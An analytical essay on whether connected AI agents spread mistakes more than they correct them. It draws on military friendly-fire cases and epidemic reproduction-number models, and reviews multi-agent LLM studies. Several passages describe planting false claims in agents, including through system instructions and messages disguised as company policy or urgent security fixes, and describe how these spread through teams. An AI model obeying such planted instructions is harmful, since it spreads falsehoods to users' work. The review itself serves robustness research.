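On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the fighters, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

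Here the pilots made the false identification, and the problem was that better information did not stop them. The Army knew where it had sent its own helicopters. GAO notes that the Air Force's accident investigation focused on command-and-control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew. A cockpit display of friendly positions, like the one Link 16 gave F-15 pilots in the trials, might well have saved the helicopters if they had also been on the network.

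The accident therefore supports the advocates more than the critics. Critics can still point out that the fighters were linked to controllers with a much wider view. A pilot who hears no warning from them has some reason to believe that no friendly aircraft are nearby, so even a gap in the shared information can mislead.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Army, the aircraft were a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, and three people died. In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt no one. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches eleven engagements, two against friendly aircraft and nine against Iraqi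 missiles.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several weaknesses but said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a one-in-a-million fault was likely to occur.

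The board's other main finding was a lack of shared awareness. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's ships lacked the links and software to routinely exchange data and agree on which target was which, although people tended to assume they did so. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was weak. Operators had also trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skill needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

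These errors came from the batteries' own equipment and training rather than spreading through a shared picture, and isolation made them harder to catch. But batteries with the same software can misclassify the same kind of target even if they never communicate, so cutting the links between them would not prevent this. AI agents that run the same model have the same weakness.

### The advocates' reply

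Advocates of sharing can cite two of these three cases in reply. Isolated units also make mistakes, and they have no one to correct them. The Patriot crews needed to know which aircraft were friendly, and the F-15 pilots needed to know where the Army's helicopters were. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended better shared awareness and more control for human operators, and did not suggest that fewer connections would have made Patriot batteries safer.

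This is a strong reply to the few critics who want to disconnect the units, but a weaker defence of sharing in general, because it depends on someone else on the network having the right information, passing it on and being listened to. On 3 July 1988, when an officer suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight, his captain only raised a hand, and the captain of Sides said nothing. More bandwidth would not have changed what either captain did. It might have helped if the F-14 label had carried a note that it was based on one brief signal, which the main computer had not recorded.

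The accidents also give limited support to the critics' claims about cascades. The Vincennes case is the only one of the three in which a false identification clearly passed from person to person, and even there it did not spread through the whole force. It convinced the cruiser's senior officers and the task force commander, but not the captain of the nearest other ship that tracked the airliner. Accidents are a biased sample too, because the Navy holds an inquiry when a ship shoots down an airliner, but nobody investigates when a message from another ship makes a crew hold its fire. Without a count of those occasions, the three cases can show how a shared picture spreads failure, but not whether it spreads failure more often than it prevents it.

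## The case that more links raise the risk only under some conditions

Whether a mistake dies out or takes over a network depends largely on the reproduction number, R, which is how many other agents each affected agent affects early on. Adding links can raise R, depending on how agents use the links and how readily they believe what they receive.

### From one agent to its neighbours

Take an agent that has adopted a false claim and has k links. While it holds the claim, it passes it along each link τ times on average (τ is the Greek letter tau), and the agent at the other end adopts it with probability q each time. The agent therefore exposes its neighbours kτ times in all, and a fraction q of those exposures succeed:

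R = q × τ × k

Suppose each of the five agents that share the file with the misreader has a 60 percent chance of opening the note about pandas before someone corrects it, and half of those that open it rely on it. Then R = 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5. If only 30 percent of those that opened it relied on it, R would be 0.9.

The difference between an R of 1.5 and an R of 0.9 is small after one step, but it compounds. In a very large network with R at 1.5, one mistake leads on average to 1.5 others, then 2.25, and about 58 in the tenth generation. With R at 0.9, the tenth generation averages 0.35, and the average total across all generations, including the original mistake, is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents. In a team of six, growth stops almost at once because no unaffected agents remain, so R describes how a spread starts but is of little use for predicting where it ends.

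The number of links, k, is only one of the three factors that determine R. Doubling k doubles R if q and τ stay the same, and much of the disagreement about dense networks is over whether they do.

### Networks in which some agents have more links

In most networks k differs from agent to agent, so it isn't obvious which value to use. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié point out in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that the reproduction number is easy to define when everyone mixes with everyone, but unclear when it could differ for each member.

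The average number of links per agent is a poor measure of how fast a claim can spread, because well-linked agents are more likely to receive a claim and then pass it to more others. In a star of six agents, where one hub is linked to the other five, the average is 10 / 6 = 1.67 links. But a hub that adopts a claim exposes five agents, and each of those can expose the hub again. Exposures therefore grow by a factor of five every two steps, or √5 (about 2.24) per step.

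That figure is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent can send to another and a 0 elsewhere. Exposures grow by this factor at each step once their proportions across the network have settled. In the star, the hub then has √5 times as much exposure as each outer agent, and each further step multiplies both by √5. If every agent has exactly k links, the largest eigenvalue is k. In general, it lies between the average and the highest number of links per agent. R is then qτ times the eigenvalue.

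| Shape, six agents, two-way links | Average links per agent | Largest eigenvalue | qτ at which R reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.67 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| Star | 1.67 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ring with extra links | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Full mesh | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

R reaches 1 sooner in the star than in the chain, which has the same number of links, or in the ring, which has one more link.

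*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that across a wide range of virus models, the network affects the threshold only through this eigenvalue. Xie and colleagues use a similar growth condition in their model of error cascades among AI agents, as does Jamshidi (2026) in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

Draief and colleagues prove that an outbreak stays small relative to a large network when R is below one and few members start out affected. An R above one doesn't always produce a large outbreak, however. On a large ring with qτ at 0.9, R is 1.8, but each newly affected agent has only one neighbour that hasn't already encountered the claim. The spread in each direction therefore continues with probability 0.9 at each step and soon stops. The eigenvalue overstates the risk here because it includes exposures that go back to an agent already affected. Those exposures matter more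 when agents forget corrections and can adopt the same claim again.

How far a mistake spreads also depends on where it starts. In a star of 101 agents with qτ at 0.09, R is 0.9. A mistake that starts at the hub reaches ten agents on average, while one that starts at an outer agent reaches about two, counting the starting agent in both cases. This difference, which R does not capture, is the reason to check a coordinator's work more carefully than a worker's.

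### Two groups that are safe apart

The same method works for groups of agents. In epidemiology, R is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries give the expected new cases in one group from a single case in another, as *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* explains for livestock disease.

Imagine a company with many research agents and many coding agents, and with these invented figures:

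| | From one affected research agent | From one affected coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| New cases among research agents | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New cases among coding agents | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the company kept the groups apart, R would be 0.8 for the research agents and 0.5 for the coding agents, so mistakes would die out in both, and someone who tested each group separately would approve both. Once the groups are connected, R is the larger solution of R² − 1.3R + 0.2 = 0, which is (1.3 + √0.89) / 2, or about 1.12. Starting from one affected research agent, the expected number of new cases is 1.2, 1.36, 1.53 and 1.71 in the first four generations, and it keeps growing by about 12 percent a generation.

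The links between the groups cause this only because they run both ways. R exceeds one here because the product of the two cross-group figures, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, is larger than (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If the company halved either cross-group figure, R would fall to exactly one. If research agents could send to coding agents but never read anything back, R would be 0.8. A research agent's mistake would still reach nine agents on average instead of the previous five, but the spread would eventually stop.

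R is the wrong measure when work only moves forward, as in a one-way chain. No mistake can return to an earlier agent, so the largest eigenvalue is zero however many forward links there are. Yet if each agent in a one-way chain of six adopts what it receives with probability 0.9, a mistake by the first agent still reaches the last 59 percent of the time. R suits teams that talk back and forth or work from the same file for a long time. For a pipeline that runs once, it is better to directly calculate the chance that a mistake reaches the end.

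### A minimum and a maximum number of links

Cutting links is an easy way to lower R, but it also deprives agents of reports that could correct them. Niu and colleagues ask whether one network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough to stop a false claim from multiplying.

Their model follows one false claim as agents move through four states: not yet met, received, adopted and rejected. An agent can reject the claim when it arrives or after spreading it, and can also check the facts before the claim arrives. A corrected agent may later lose its correction and become vulnerable again, for instance when the correction drops out of the text it can still read.

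These movements determine q and τ. The adoption chance q is the share of agents that hold no correction when the claim arrives, multiplied by the chance that such an agent adopts the claim before rejecting it. If a quarter of agents have already checked the facts and two thirds of the rest would adopt the claim, q is 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. The exposure τ is the rate at which an affected agent sends the claim along a link, multiplied by the time until someone corrects the agent. At 0.06 messages an hour and two hours to a correction, τ is 0.12. Correcting agents in one hour would halve both τ and R. The critics assume without saying so that corrections arrive too late, and τ is the term that includes this delay.

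The accuracy requirement is Condorcet's majority vote again, with each agent combining its own report with one from each neighbour. In the worked example there are 32 agents, each report is right with probability p = 0.65, and the target is to be right 90 percent of the time. Fifteen reports fall just short and seventeen are just enough, so each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. (A sixteenth report doesn't help, because it only adds the possibility of a tie.)

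The spread requirement is that R stays below one. If every agent has at least 16 links, the average number of links is at least 16, and so is the largest eigenvalue, so R is at least 16qτ. A network in which every agent has exactly 16 links achieves this minimum. If 16qτ is one or more, no arrangement of links can meet both requirements. If it is less than one, a network in which all agents have the same number of links meets both requirements when that number is at least 16 and less than 1 / (qτ).

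With τ at 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt the claim:

| Adoption chance q | R with 16 links each | R in the full mesh, 31 links each | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

When agents are sceptical, even a full mesh is safe. When they are moderately credulous, a middle range of link counts keeps R below one and still meets the 90 percent accuracy target. For the most credulous agents, R stays below one only with 12 links or fewer, and with 12 links a majority of 13 reports is right only 87 percent of the time. A designer who could accept 87 percent accuracy could use 12 links, but R would be 0.96, which leaves almost no margin.

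Each agent's accuracy, p, matters just as much. If p were 0.8, each agent would need only four neighbours to reach the target, and R would be 0.32 even at q = 2/3. If p were 0.55, a majority vote would need more than 150 reports, so no team of 32 could reach the target. The conflict between accuracy and safety is therefore greatest for agents of moderate accuracy.

This argument's weak point is that its two halves describe different agents. In the accuracy half, an agent follows the majority of 17 reports, but in the spread half it adopts a claim with a fixed probability each time it hears it, whatever its other neighbours say. If the agent followed the majority, one false report would change its conclusion only when the other 16 split eight to eight, which happens about 9 percent of the time. With q at 0.09, R at 16 links would be 0.18. With four links, a single report is decisive about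 31 percent of the time. For agents that vote, q therefore falls as links increase, which offsets at least part of the added exposure. Niu and colleagues describe the accuracy calculation and the experiments on spread as separate evidence, and the middle range is not a measured property of real teams.

The accuracy half also assumes that the reports are independent. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) compared networks of five Qwen3-8B agents, most of which shared correlated evidence. Accuracy was 58 percent in a ring, 57 percent in a star and 52 percent in the full mesh. For such a team, extra links add risk without the gain in accuracy that would justify them.

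### When each sender has a fixed budget

So far each new link has added τ exposures to the total. Suppose instead that an affected agent can make only b exposures in total while it holds the claim, and divides them equally among its k links. Each link then carries b / k, and

R = q × (b / k) × k = qb

The number of links cancels out of R. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for irregular networks too, as long as every agent has someone to send to. Each affected agent, whether it has many links or few, makes b exposures and so produces qb new cases on average, which makes each generation, on average, qb times as large as the last. With b at 1.8 and q at 1/3, R is 0.6 in both a ring and a full mesh.

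The idea has a precedent in the study of disease. In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) compared infected individuals who contact all their neighbours at each step with others who contact only one. The epidemic threshold depends on the network in the first case but is the same for every network in the second, where the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix is always one.

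Gómez and colleagues also examined cases in between, in which an infected individual makes a fixed number of contacts at random and may pick the same neighbour twice. By their formula, an agent that sends four messages reaches an average of 2.7 different neighbours if it has four links, 3.6 if it has 16 and 3.8 if it has 31. More links still help the claim spread, because fewer messages go to the same agent twice, but the gain soon levels off. In their simulation of an air-transport network of 3,618 airports, it took around a thousand contacts per step for the infection to spread as if every neighbour were contacted.

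Real teams of agents resemble both cases. A public board is the clearest example of fixed exposure per link. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which agents communicate only through a shared space that all of them can read and write to. A post takes its author the same effort whether five agents read it or fifty, so each agent that joins the team adds another exposure. Link 16 also worked this way.

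The rationed case appears in experiments that limit communication. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave teams delivery budgets of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and counted every delivered copy of a message against them. With 64 tokens, an agent could send a 16-token note to at most four others, however many links it had. Unlike the budget in the formula, this one can't be divided into ever smaller shares, because the experimenters withheld any message longer than the remaining budget.

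Many working systems fall in between. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of coding agents that message one another by name. An agent has to message each member separately to reach the whole team, so a broadcast costs more as the team grows, but the documentation sets no cap on the total. The agents can also share a task list, which works more like a board. In such a team, R may depend on density for one channel and hardly at all for another.

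Limits on reading can have the same effect as limits on sending. If every agent posts one note to a board and each can read only three, then each note gets three readers on average, whether the team has ten members or a hundred. A board therefore behaves like the unlimited case only while agents read most of it.

But a ration also limits true reports. If an agent has 16 neighbours who can each send to only two others, it won't receive 16 reports, and the accuracy calculation above no longer holds. The outcome then depends on how well agents use the ration. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, an agent held a table of service decisions and another agent needed one entry. The team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent whatever fitted into 64 tokens, and all 100 within the same limit when the second agent said which entry it needed.

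A designer can also lower k directly by limiting the number of links. *TodyComm* (2026) tested teams of six in which some agents were adversarial, and limited each agent to one or two links for receiving or sending. When four of the six were adversarial, a limit of one link improved accuracy substantially over no limit, and a limit of two improved it less. The system also learns which links to use, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having fewer links and how much from choosing better ones.

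### Simulated teams and a test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues checked the theory with 21,000 simulated runs. The runs used 32 agents with 8 to 30 links each, the same three adoption chances, and either fixed exposure per link or a fixed budget of 1.8 per sender. A run counted as a cascade if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

With fixed exposure per link and q at 1/3, raising the number of links from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with a cascade from 4.6 to 19.6 percent. With q at 2/3, the share rose from 26.6 to 58.4 percent. Cascades become more common as R passes one, but the change is gradual. Some false claims cascaded by chance when R was below one, and many died out early when R was well above one.

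With a fixed budget and q at 2/3, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share of cascades still ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 percent. The number of links therefore affects how far a claim spreads even when it doesn't change R. The simulated agents follow the model's rules, so the runs test the mathematics, not whether AI agents behave this way.

The researchers planted a false answer in one of six copies of the language model grok-4.3, using 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. In every network, one third of exposed neighbours adopted the claim, as the formula assumes. The average number of adopters therefore rose in proportion to the number of links, from 0.667 with two links to 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five.

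The design guaranteed this match, so it is less impressive than it looks. Each agent saw a reliability figure for its own correct source, either 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and a figure of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the report with the higher figure, or answered "unsure" when the figures were equal. Only agents shown 0.74 or 0.78, two of the six figures, could therefore be misled. The researchers rotated the figures evenly across positions, so one third of exposed neighbours had to adopt the false answer, and dividing the number of links by three gives the averages in advance. The experiment shows that grok-4.3 can follow a displayed reliability rule consistently, but not how often agents believe false claims when nobody tells them how reliable each source is.

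The same design explains why the false answer spread no further with five links per agent than with four. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the answer spread until it stopped. On average, it reached 20 percent of the other five agents when each agent had two links, and 33 percent when each had four or five. At most two agents in the team could ever adopt the answer, or just one other if it was planted with one of those two, which averages out to 33 percent of the others. Four links were already enough to reach everyone who could be misled. Although R was above one in the two denser networks, the false answer never reached more than two further agents.

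### Whether the adoption chance stays constant

Experiments in which models decide how to respond to their peers suggest that q varies between exposures and with the number of links, whereas the formula treats it as constant.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 copies of a small model, mistral:7b, on simulated social networks. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The agents therefore did not respond to just the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, or to just the number.

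The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it with probability 0.82; for the other three posts, the probability was at most 0.23. Multiplying these probabilities by three contacts gives an R of about 2.5 for the gun rights post and at most 0.7 for the others, in the same network and with the same model.

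More contacts usually made large cascades easier to start, but they made it harder for the gun-rights post to spread widely. When agents had two contacts on average, about 3 percent of them had to start sharing the post before it reached half the network. With five contacts, it took 6 percent. A single sharer makes up a large part of what an agent with two or three contacts sees, but is easier to ignore when the agent has many contacts. So for a claim that agents accept readily from one source, extra links can protect the network by reducing each source's influence. But the prompt told the agents to maximise engagement, so the study measured willingness to repost rather than belief.

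In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. The probability followed an S-curve, staying low for the first few endorsements and then rising steeply. For a plausible claim, it reached 50% when three expert peers accepted the claim, but took about nine when the peers were unreliable.

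With an S-curve, one mistaken agent may convince almost no others, so R measured from a single mistake is close to zero. But several agents that make the same mistake at once can still start a cascade. A low R therefore doesn't mean a team is safe if its members run the same model or if an attacker can plant a claim in several places.

The arrangement of links also had an effect that R does not capture. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks of 30 agents with the same average number of links. Some were clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other, and others had nearly random links. In the end, 67 percent of agents in the clustered networks held the claim, compared with 43 percent in the random ones. The largest eigenvalue would not predict this advantage, since it is never lower in an irregular network than in a regular one with the same average number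 of links. Clustering helps the claim spread because an agent's neighbours can convince one another and then endorse it together.

Once all the agents believed the claim, they kept believing it after the researchers removed the committed believers who had pushed it. The time to a correction, and with it τ, may therefore increase as a claim becomes more popular. The main results held for a second small model and for claims about commuting times. However, the prompt told agents that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which probably explains some of the S-curve.

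Extra links can also make an established agreement harder to overturn. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents who had already settled on one of two words, using response patterns extracted from four language models. The study then added agents who always used the other word and measured how many it took to switch the whole population. For most of the models, sparser networks were easier to switch than a full mesh. Agents met in pairs, and the total number of meetings per round was the same in every network, so extra links didn't add contact. This is close to the fixed-budget case, where density should not affect R, but here density offered some protection.

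The committed agents' position in the network mattered more than the network's density. In the most unequal network, they had to make up 35 percent of the population if they occupied the least-linked positions, 16 percent if their positions were random, and 3 percent if they occupied the hubs.

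## Do connected AI agents spread mistakes more than they correct them?

Connected agents tend to correct more mistakes than they spread when at least one of them checks a result against other evidence. They tend to spread more when a mistake enters through something the others trust, such as a coordinator or an agent's standing instructions. The number of links between agents seems to matter less than either of these conditions, which helps explain why the main experiments appear to contradict each other.

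Shen and colleagues found that one agent's mistake did the most damage in a full mesh and the least in a chain. But Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that faulty agents did the most damage in chains. When Xie and colleagues planted a falsehood in six agent frameworks, nearly every team came to accept it, however its agents were connected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found the highest "error amplification" among agents that had no links to one another.

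### A planted mistake and a planted right answer

Of the four experiments, the one by Shen and colleagues comes closest to varying only the number of links. Six copies of GPT-3.5 with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers started with a full mesh and removed links at random until only a chain was left. In each network, they planted either a wrong answer or a right one in a single agent.

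If every agent is equally likely to change the team's answer, the extra links in the mesh amplified planted mistakes and planted right answers by nearly the same amount. Under that assumption, a mistake changes the answer about 2.2 times as often in the mesh as in the chain, and a right answer does so about 2.0 times as often. These ratios leave out the index's weighting, which marks down well-linked agents by multiplying the mesh's result by 0.45 and the chain's by about 0.80. With the weighting included, a mistake had up to 19 percent less effect in the chain than in the mesh, and a right answer had 10.5 percent more effect in the mesh than in the chain, so extra links appear to help mistakes more than corrections.

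Amplifying wrong and right dissenters equally can still do net harm, because an agent that disagrees with a competent team is usually wrong. Suppose each of six agents is right with probability 0.65, independently of the others. Exactly one agent is wrong on 6 × 0.65⁵ × 0.35 = 24 percent of questions, and exactly one is right on 6 × 0.65 × 0.35⁵ = 2 percent. Doubling the influence of every lone dissenter would then introduce far more errors than it corrected. The experiment's results don't reflect this difference in frequency, because wrong and right answers were planted equally often.

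But accuracy peaked at medium density, even though by that reasoning the chain should have been the most accurate network. Links must also have helped in ways that changing one agent does not reveal, probably on questions where the team was split. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which makes sense if the designer can tell them apart. AgentDropout and AgentPrune, two existing methods that learn which links to keep, balanced the two effects no better than random networks of medium density.

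GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the distinction between the two effects is more likely to hold for newer models.

### Where the mistake enters

Xie and colleagues planted a notice about a data source in teams of AI agents built on six frameworks. It reached every agent in every run of five frameworks, and an average of 89 percent of agents in the sixth, LangChain. When agents were connected in a chain, the notice spread one agent at a time. In a star, it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in a mesh, it reached every agent within three steps. The teams had only three or four agents. Some included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the notice.

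These figures provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the researchers had put the notice in an agent's system instructions, which models are trained to follow. In another experiment, they put a false claim in an ordinary message instead. It reached the team's final result in at most 12 percent of runs for every reported combination of framework and task except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the figure was 47 percent. The first experiment measured whether agents adopted the falsehood, while the second measured whether it contaminated the finished work, so the gap between the results can't be attributed entirely to where the falsehood entered.

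The wording of the message also made a large difference. A claim presented as company policy or as an urgent security fix reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks, but in 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. The shape of the network can't explain this gap, because CrewAI and LangGraph, one of the five, both use a star network. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework routes messages and reuses their content.

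An honest mistake rarely claims official approval, so the plain message is a better guide to ordinary errors. A coordinator's mistake is an exception, because its workers receive it as an instruction. Xie and colleagues planted a falsehood at different points in the two star-shaped frameworks. When it started with the coordinator at the hub, it reached an infection rate of 100 percent in both. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. If a mistake were equally likely to start with any of the four agents, the average infection rate would be 32 percent in LangGraph and 37 percent in CrewAI. Testing only the hub or only the workers would therefore give a misleading estimate of the risk.

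### A model of spread fitted to real teams

Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the spread they observed. In each round, an agent that holds a claim drops it with probability δ (delta), and each neighbour that holds the claim passes it to an unaffected agent with probability β (beta). While few agents hold the claim, their expected number is multiplied each round by about

1 − δ + βλ

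where λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. The claim therefore grows at first if βλ is greater than δ. This is the familiar condition that R exceeds one: an agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so R = βλ/δ.

The researchers estimated β and δ from teams of five agents over five rounds, with twenty runs for each network shape. The shapes determine the eigenvalues below.

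| Shape, five agents | β | δ | λ | βλ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The condition does not predict how the claim spreads in the chain, as expected when work only moves forward. Because λ is zero there, the condition predicts that the claim will die out, but each link passed it on so reliably that it reached 92 percent of agents.

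Each link in the mesh was much less likely to pass on the claim than each link in the chain, which fits the earlier evidence that agents with more neighbours give less weight to any one of them. Repeated exposure made up for this. Once all four of an agent's neighbours held the claim, the agent's chance of adopting it in the next round was 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 percent.

The "claim" behind these estimates was a random codeword, and the researchers counted an agent as affected if its output repeated the codeword. An agent could hardly recognise a meaningless codeword as false, so it isn't surprising that δ was close to zero. The estimates measure how readily text spreads through a team, but they are weak evidence of how readily agents believe what they read.

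The same model fitted less closely when the researchers applied it to the runs in which they had planted false claims. For CrewAI, β was 0.22 and δ was 0.02. With four agents in a star, λ is 1.73, so R is about 19, but only 42 percent of these runs ended with a contaminated result. In LangGraph, also with four agents in a star, β was 0.47 and 99.7 percent of runs ended with a contaminated result. The growth condition predicts early spread in both frameworks, but it does not predict that LangGraph will fail more than twice as often as CrewAI. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk, and that seems right for teams this small.

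The researchers also argue that mistakes become harder to reverse as work proceeds. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a workflow, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. This measure would rise with delay even if every late correction succeeded immediately. It indicates how much work would have to be redone, but not whether agents resist late correction. To show resistance, the researchers would have had to report how often corrections worked at each step.

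The amount of rework still matters. In the pandas example, correcting the mistake before anyone writes code means changing one line of the shared file, while correcting it after the tests have passed means rewriting both the program and the tests.

### Whether anyone rechecks the work

Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one version of the experiment, they rewrote the agent's role so that it would introduce subtle errors. In the other, they left its role unchanged and corrupted a fifth of the lines in each message it sent. The systems wrote programs, solved math problems with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

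| Shape | Systems | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | A tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | An assistant or programmer | A user agent or assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | A judge or critic | 5.5% |

The systems in this ranking differ in whether the final agent has more than one answer to compare. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge reads both answers, so if one debater is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's sound answer. In a chain, the coder writes the only version of the program, so the tester may notice that something is wrong but has no second program to use instead. The number of links doesn't explain the ranking, because by the paper's formal definitions, a chain and a hierarchy of the same size both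 have one fewer link than they have agents.

Huang and colleagues offer this explanation too, along with a more general one about clear leadership in hierarchies. The comparison of answers is more convincing because it doesn't require the judge to be a good leader, or even a particularly good judge. It could be tested easily by adding a second coder to a chain, letting the tester see both programs, and measuring how much of the gap closes, but none of these four studies did this.

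The systems differed in size and tasks as well as shape. They had between two and five agents, and Camel had only two, so its single connection could equally count as a very short two-way chain. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, where a faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in translation. Depending on how the researchers averaged the results, this difference in tasks may have made chains and flat groups look worse than hierarchies. It can't explain the gap between chains and flat groups, because each included one programming-only system.

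Without a faulty agent, teams beat a single agent by about five points on average, on both models. A chain that loses 23.7 points to a faulty agent would lose an advantage of that size if one of its agents were this faulty in about one task in five. A hierarchy would lose it if this happened in nine tasks in ten. The comparison is biased against teams because a single agent can also be faulty, with no other agent to correct it.

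Some teams scored higher after the researchers corrupted their messages. The largest gain, 12.1 percent, came from MAD on GPT-3.5 when it judged texts. A visible error may have made the debaters check the rest of the argument more carefully. But this was the best result among many combinations, so it may also be partly due to chance.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the first mistake, so the results can show what happens after a mistake but not how many mistakes agents make on their own compared with how many they catch. Kim and colleagues planted no mistakes when they compared a single agent with several kinds of team, typically with three working agents, on six sets of tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of task set, team design and model, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.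 Each team had the same limit on total steps as the single agent.

Teams whose agents communicated had a factual error rate 22.7 percent lower on average than a single agent's, while teams whose agents worked separately had a rate 4.6 percent higher. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies that connected agents correct more mistakes than they spread, at least in small teams.

The improvement was clearest for contradictions and omissions. Agents contradicted themselves or their stated premises in 16.8 percent of cases when they worked separately, 11.5 percent when they debated as peers, and 9.1 percent when a coordinator reviewed their work. They omitted previously established facts in 24.1, 11.2 and 8.3 percent of cases, respectively.

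Calculation errors were an exception. Small mistakes in rounding and units built up in 23.2 percent of cases when agents worked separately and in 18.3 percent with either peer debate or a coordinator. In a hybrid team, which had a coordinator and also let workers message each other, the figure rose to 26.4 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to rounding errors that passed between agents. A slightly wrong number is harder to notice than a contradiction because it looks much like a right one, so another agent has little reason to question it.

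The separate agents had no links to each other, and the program that collected their work also joined the three outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. The results show that three unchecked answers are no better than one, but not that isolated agents have to do badly, since a vote would have needed no communication among them.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification ratios of 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid team and 4.4 for a coordinator. They define the ratio as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many mistakes. They estimated this extra work from the text that agents produced during a run.

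A second ratio in the paper does compare failures, dividing a team's failure rate by the single agent's. The paper gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, but the average success rates imply slightly lower values, which are shown in the last column.

| Team | Success rate | Amplification ratio from run records | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
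| Separate agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Separate agents failed more often, but by 18 percent rather than seventeenfold. Peer debate had the highest success rate despite a ratio of 7.8, well above the coordinator's. The ratio is also an odd measure of how mistakes spread between agents, because it is highest for the separate agents, which never read one another's work and for which the paper records no coordination failures. Their mistakes went into the final output unchecked rather than spreading from one agent to another.

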